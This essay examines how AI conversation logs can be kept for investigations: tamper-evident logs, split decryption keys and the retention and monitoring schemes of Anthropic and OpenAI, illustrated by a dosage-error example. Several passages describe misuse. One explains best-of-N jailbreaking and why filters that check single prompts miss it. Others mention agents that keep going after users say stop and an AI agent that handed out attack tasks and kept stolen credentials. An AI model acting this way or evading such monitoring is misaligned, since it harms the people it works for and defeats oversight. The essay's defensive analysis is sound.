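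Cost is a weak argument against tamper-evident logs. In tests on simulated work, recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Posting the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A service with a million conversations a day and ten events in each would pay about $230 a day on the cheap blockchain and add about 5 gigabytes of logs daily, with more needed for longer conversations.

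The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid logging it. An investigator would therefore lack one of the records that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary.

The recorder derives all the event keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted event key. To erase one event permanently, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key as well. Independent random keys, like those of Boneh and Lipton, avoid this problem but require the company to store more keys.

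Other proposals put the log under someone else's control. Kodathala's system checks an agent's actions on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, and adds at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs and timestamps the record of a whole agent session. *Mandato* would use timestamps from officially recognised European providers. Courts presume these timestamps are accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

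Attested hardware could also analyse many sealed records at once. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside such hardware so auditors can check a model without exposing the model or sensitive data. Similarly, an approved program could count wrong doses across thousands of sealed chats and release only the total. The keyholders would have to trust the program with thousands of keys, so the register should list this kind of analysis separately.

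### The dosage example with three keyholders

Suppose the provider, a health regulator and a patients' organisation chosen by the user each hold one share of the decryption key, and any two can open a record together. The provider keeps the encrypted conversations for six months. Times, model versions and memory changes remain readable, as in a metadata-only log.

When the hospital suspects the assistant on day 34, it can ask the holders to stop destroying keys without anyone having to read anything yet. When the report arrives on day 75, the investigator uses the metadata to find the day 9 session. The provider and the patients' organisation then open the sessions from days 1 and 9. The investigator can compare the two doses and look for the cause in the prompt, the web page, the reasoning text and the code's output. The other three sessions stay sealed, and the register gains two entries.

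If the provider refuses to cooperate, the regulator and the patients' organisation can open the records without its share of the key. They would still need the encrypted text, which the provider could delete, so one of them should hold a copy.

The provider and the regulator can also open the records together against the user's wishes. Shamir's method can prevent this if some holders get more shares than others. For example, if there are four shares, any three open a record, and the user's representative has two, the provider and the regulator cannot open a record without the representative.

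| | One share each, two needed | Representative has two of four shares, three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and representative | Can open | Can open |
| Regulator and representative | Can open | Can open |
| Provider and regulator | Can open | Cannot open |
| Any holder alone | Cannot open | Cannot open |
| Who can make a record unreadable | Any two holders, by destroying their shares | The representative alone, or the provider and regulator together |

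The last row shows that a holder whose consent is always necessary can also destroy the evidence. If the user asks for deletion on day 40, a representative with a veto can carry it out immediately, and the investigation on day 75 will fail. With equal shares, the representative needs one other holder to agree to the deletion.

Equal shares are better when the same fault may be harming other people. A veto suits the most intimate services, such as a speech implant, where secret access may be more dangerous than lost evidence. The provider should never have a veto, because it could then destroy the proof of its own mistake.

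Encrypting parts of a conversation with separate keys would make either version fairer. The key holders could then destroy the key to the user's remarks about a marriage and keep the key to the part about the dose.

Sealing also reduces the privacy loss from keeping logs longer. In the earlier example of a service that holds 180 million conversations under a six-month rule, investigators who opened 20 a day would make only 3,600 of them readable over six months.

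### If the holders collude or a court compels them

Two holders can secretly combine their shares, and the cryptography can't prevent it. Choosing holders with opposing interests helps, since a patients' organisation has little reason to collude with the provider. But a small organisation may depend on the provider for funding or have poor security.

Courts can also compel holders to hand over their keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their recorder protects events that aren't being audited only when the audit is cooperative, because a court order for the batch key exposes the whole batch. If the key is split, a court needs shares from two holders. Placing the holders in different countries would make the shares harder to obtain, but it would also slow down legitimate investigations.

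Destroying a key on schedule protects a record from later orders. But a legal hold could require the holders to stop destroying keys, much as the 2025 order stopped OpenAI from deleting chats. The law would also have to limit what people may do with an opened record, as it does for cockpit recordings.

### Whether everything reached the log

A hash chain can expose changes to existing records, but not events that nobody recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore argues that auditors must check a log's completeness separately from its integrity. To check completeness, they need a second record that the agent does not write.

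Zhao gives the example of an agent that sends emails. Every message has to pass through a mail server, so an auditor can compare the server's list with the agent's. For a chat assistant, the user's device could keep the second record. With each answer, the assistant would send the device a hash of the new log entry to store. If the provider's log had no matching entry on day 75, the user could prove that an entry was missing.

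Such receipts would not cover web searches or memory changes that are not visible to the device. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every tool call through an attested program that records it, which would make omissions harder but not impossible.

### Broken hardware and stored ciphertext

Researchers have repeatedly defeated trusted hardware. *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, an attack that uses tampered memory modules, and acknowledges that its design depends on the hardware makers. *OpenPcc* does not try to stop side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory use.

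Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get physical access to a server, so it limits the damage by hiding users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers. An attacker who compromises one server therefore cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect log entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, but earlier entries can stay safe if their keys are no longer on it. In the dosage example, a break-in on day 20 could expose the sessions from days 25 and 33. The sessions from days 1, 9 and 17 would remain sealed, because the server had already sent their shares away and deleted the keys.

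A thief could copy the encrypted logs now and read them later if a flaw is found in the encryption, even if the key has been destroyed. Boneh and Lipton recommended unusually strong encryption to guard against this, since backups may last for decades. Shamir's shares would stay secure despite such a flaw, but they protect only the key.

The provider should therefore also delete the encrypted text wherever it can, and rely on key destruction for backups it cannot reach. It can keep the hashes so that the chain can still be checked. However, a thief who already has a copy will keep it, and a medical history can remain embarrassing for a lifetime.

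## Monitoring records kept by the customer

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced a simpler alternative to the sealed log for keeping private conversations from an AI company's staff. The business that uses the model stores the conversations, and the provider's software checks them for misuse. The idea came out of a dispute over zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider stores no conversations.

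### What zero data retention covers

AI companies offer zero data retention (ZDR) to selected business customers, mostly those that connect a model to their own software. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that it normally keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It leaves ZDR customers' prompts and responses out of those logs.

The promise does not cover every case. Some optional features, such as saved conversation threads, still store text on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it. An encrypted cache can remain for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. If the model uses another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

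OpenAI told customers that the newspapers' demand to preserve chats in the copyright case did not affect businesses using ZDR through its API, because the company had none of their conversations to preserve.

Customers can rarely check that a provider keeps its promise. In November 2026, security researchers reported using canary tokens, decoy strings that raise an alert if someone uses them, to test companies that host AI models. Some hosts had suffered data leaks or appeared to be breaking their own data policies, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such hosts, dropped three of them and removed 125 connection points from its zero data retention (ZDR) list, some only as a precaution. A canary token can expose a broken promise, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a host kept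 its promise, because the host could store the text without anyone using the decoy.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires data to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. Businesses with ZDR contracts had to turn retention on to use the new models, though they could keep ZDR with older ones. The rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Covered Models*.

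Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each has a 1 in 500 chance of getting through, 300 attempts have a 45% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record may miss the attack, which would be obvious to anyone looking at all 300 prompts together.

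Misuse can also be spread across different topics. In an example from OpenAI, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another. Both are ordinary questions for a security engineer.

Under the 30-day rule, every prompt and response is stored and scanned by automated systems. Anthropic's staff cannot read the text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after the software flags it. A tamper-proof access log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic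 can keep flagged content for up to two years.

Many regulated businesses would not accept data retention by the provider. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because of the GDPR and other privacy rules. That overstates what the GDPR forbids, since the regulation lets a company store personal data with an outside firm under a suitable contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately describes retention by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR.

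Customers told Anthropic that if another company stores their data, they have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Many also have strict rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests reasoning in AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

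### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI presented its alternative on 19 August in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) set it directly against Anthropic's rule. OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. With Private Safety Processing (PSP), a ZDR customer's data moves through these steps:

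1. The customer sends a prompt, and OpenAI's existing safety software checks that single exchange.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems compare related exchanges and look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round a safeguard or an agent that continues after the user tells it to stop.
4. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
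5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to send OpenAI the conversations, for example to appeal.

The customer must set up the storage and meet technical requirements that OpenAI describes in a separate implementation guide. OpenAI does not specify in its general documentation how long the customer must keep the text.

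In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text itself in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least one of its services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of the other requests for automated review. A sample would help OpenAI measure how common a problem is but could easily miss the one session an investigator needs.

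OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It can then move them to Private Retention, or to Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, staff may read content that the software flags. ZDR is therefore more conditional than OpenAI suggested in its August announcement.

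### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 customers and a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for their internal applications.

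Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It works as follows:

1. The customer uses Claude, and the prompts and responses go to the customer's own cloud account. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
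2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it, and sets up the access log.
3. Automated software reads a moving window of recent traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen passwords, and agents that exceed their users' intentions.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its other security tools.
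5. The team looks up the relevant conversations in its own records and decides what to do.

Anthropic uses the term "Safety Case" for an alert about a possible danger, whereas in engineering it usually means a reasoned argument that a system is safe. Anthropic's Safety Cases contain no prompts or responses, so a security team can use one to decide where to look but cannot determine from it alone what happened.

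Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that turns on only the storage option may still be agreeing to human review of flagged conversations. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring software, and the data stays within that cloud provider's systems.

The table compares the 30-day rule with the versions of EFS and PSP that give the customer the most control.

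| | 30-day rule | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| When it expires | After 30 days, unless flagged or legally required | After 30 days or under the customer's own policy (accounts differ) | Not specified in OpenAI's general documentation |
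| What the provider's staff can read | Conversations opened for review | No conversations | The category and severity of an alert |

Investigations depend on how long EFS records are kept, and sources disagree about this. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would continue on the customer's servers, while The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window". If customers can choose a very short period, the monitoring will miss slow attacks, so Anthropic has a reason to set a minimum retention period.

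### How software reads what staff cannot

Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the stored conversations, but the monitoring software needs access to the decrypted text, at least briefly, no matter where the customer stores it.

OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes how this works in an existing product that lets customers manage their own keys. OpenAI encrypts the data with a working key, then has the customer's master key encrypt the working key. It stores the encrypted working key next to the data. To read the data, OpenAI's software sends the encrypted working key to the customer's key service, which decrypts it and sends it back. OpenAI never has access to the master key, but its software can read the text whenever the customer's key service decrypts the working key.

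If PSP works in a similar way, the customer can cut off access by refusing further requests. But the customer cannot tell from the encryption alone what the software does with the decrypted text. For example, a faulty update could copy a conversation into an error report. A trusted execution environment could let the customer check which program was running, but neither company mentioned one when it announced its system.

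In early September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for not explaining how their software would read the data. Neither had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for flagging a conversation. OpenAI has since added references to a PSP white paper to its documentation. A white paper can explain the design, but customers would still need an outside audit to know whether OpenAI's servers match it.

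It is also unclear how much data the software retains. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining something. OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs can include its software's scores for a conversation, and the ZDR terms expressly exclude only the customer's content. A series of scores for "self-harm" or "weapons" could reveal a lot about someone even after the provider has deleted the conversation's text. It could also help an investigator work out when a problem began.

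### When the customer is the suspect

These systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to run attacks through Claude, the bank wants to catch the thief and has the conversations it needs to do so. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. Pogorelec cites an Anthropic report on an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

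If a company uses an agent to break into a competitor's database and the monitoring software detects it, the alert goes to the company that ordered the attack. Under PSP, OpenAI at least learns the category and severity and can close the account. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer but doesn't state whether Anthropic also receives them. Either way, the provider has no copy of the conversation to show the competitor or the police, and the attacker can delete its own.

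OpenAI responds that it can enforce its rules using the signal alone, and that customers can send the text to appeal. Only an innocent company that loses access has a good reason to send it. OpenAI could treat a refusal as suspicious, but a law firm may have to refuse because the conversation contains a client's secrets. OpenAI cannot easily distinguish that firm from a criminal without the text.

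Anthropic says that human review still helps to confirm misuse and clear false alarms. Its customers wanted this done by their own employees, who already have the training and permission to handle the material. This works well for confidentiality, but it does not make the reviewers independent. For example, a bank's security team may be reluctant to report that the bank's AI agent broke into someone else's system.

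Gogia does not consider PSP a forensic record and notes that OpenAI has never presented it as one. He says the companies' original approaches differed in who would hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case evidence with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. Customers now have to do most of the investigating, and OpenAI's terms also make ZDR customers responsible for their users' conduct and for any legally required reports.

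OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in 2025 because she had an ordinary ChatGPT account. If she had used another company's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model with PSP, OpenAI's staff would have seen at most an alert about violence and its severity. The other company, which might have had no trained reviewers, would have had to read the chats and decide whether to call the police.

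### Getting the records from outside

An outside investigator needs the customer's consent or a legal order to obtain the conversations. A court can order the customer to produce them, as it can with any other business record. It is an open question whether someone suing the AI provider could also obtain them, and neither company had addressed it by early September.

American civil procedure requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A plaintiff could argue that a provider has some control over logs its software can read. The provider would reply that the customer owns the storage, holds the keys and can end the provider's access at any time. The provider's argument seems stronger, particularly if its contract gives it no right to take copies.

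Moving the records to customers also makes mass disclosure harder. The newspapers obtained 20 million chats from OpenAI because it held them all. If thousands of businesses each held their own, a plaintiff would have to approach them separately, and a single court order or break-in could not expose everyone's records. But researchers would find it harder to estimate how often a model makes a particular mistake.

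For the same reason, a fault that affects many customers may go unnoticed. In the earlier example of 40 hospitals that each see one strange dose, the vendor could spot the pattern, but here it might not. The monitoring software might be able to read every hospital's data, but it looks for misuse and would not count dosage errors unless the provider and the hospitals agreed to add that.

A customer can also alter its records before handing them over. The provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of each exchange instead of the text, as in the tamper-evident logs described earlier.

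### The exception for child abuse images

Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the software flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI says other leading AI providers have the same obligation.

Providers can promise that staff will not read customers' conversations and still make a narrow exception for serious harm. The exception allows only the flagged image to be kept, so it exposes little else. But after a false alarm, a stranger could still see a patient's medical photograph or a parent's picture of a child's rash.

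A similar exception for dangerous medical advice would be much harder to write, because nothing about the wrong dose looked suspicious on day 9.

### The dosage example with a hospital and a consumer

Suppose a hospital runs the assistant on a Claude model with EFS. No Safety Case would warn the hospital on day 9, because the software would not check for dosage errors. But the hospital would still have the prompts and responses, since the system stores ordinary conversations as well as suspicious ones. In this respect, EFS helps investigators more than plain ZDR does, although its purpose is to catch attackers.

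The outcome then depends on how long the hospital keeps the records. Thirty days is enough only if someone freezes them soon after the injury, while six months leaves time for a report on day 75. Keeping them longer exposes more patients if someone breaks into the hospital's systems, but not if someone breaks into Anthropic's.

The records may still be incomplete, since Pogorelec's description covers inputs and outputs but does not mention the model's hidden reasoning. The assistant's memory could be easier to trace. OpenAI's ZDR, for instance, excludes saved threads and some agent features, so a hospital that wants full protection has to store memory notes in its own software. It could then compare each note with the conversation that produced it.

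OpenAI's health care terms exclude live web searches, so a hospital that follows them for patient data has to use OpenAI's stored copies of web pages. The hospital's assistant could still have copied the wrong figure from a stored page, but it should not have copied it from a live search.

If the hospital's memory software dropped the decimal point, the hospital holds the evidence of its own error. It might blame the model, and the provider would have no copy to defend itself with. If the model misread a correct figure, the provider needs the hospital to send the day 9 session so it can find and fix the fault. Either way, the patient's access depends on the hospital and the medical privacy rules. The patient did not choose where the conversation is stored and does not hold the key.

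A person who uses Claude or ChatGPT directly gets none of these arrangements. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not change its consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. Neither EFS nor PSP lets an individual store the records or hold the keys. Someone who discusses an abortion on a personal account therefore has less control over the record than a bank covered by these arrangements has over its own records.

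The consumer's incident may be easier to investigate, however, because OpenAI would probably still have the day 9 session on day 75 and could examine it without a hospital's permission. The consumer would still have to rely on OpenAI to investigate its own product, or go to court for the internal records.

People who use a small company's health app, built on either provider's model, could be in the weakest position. If the provider lets that company use customer storage, the company holds the only full record, but it may lack a hospital's legal duties and the staff to investigate. If the company goes out of business between day 34 and day 75 and closes its cloud account, the record of the day 9 conversation will be lost.
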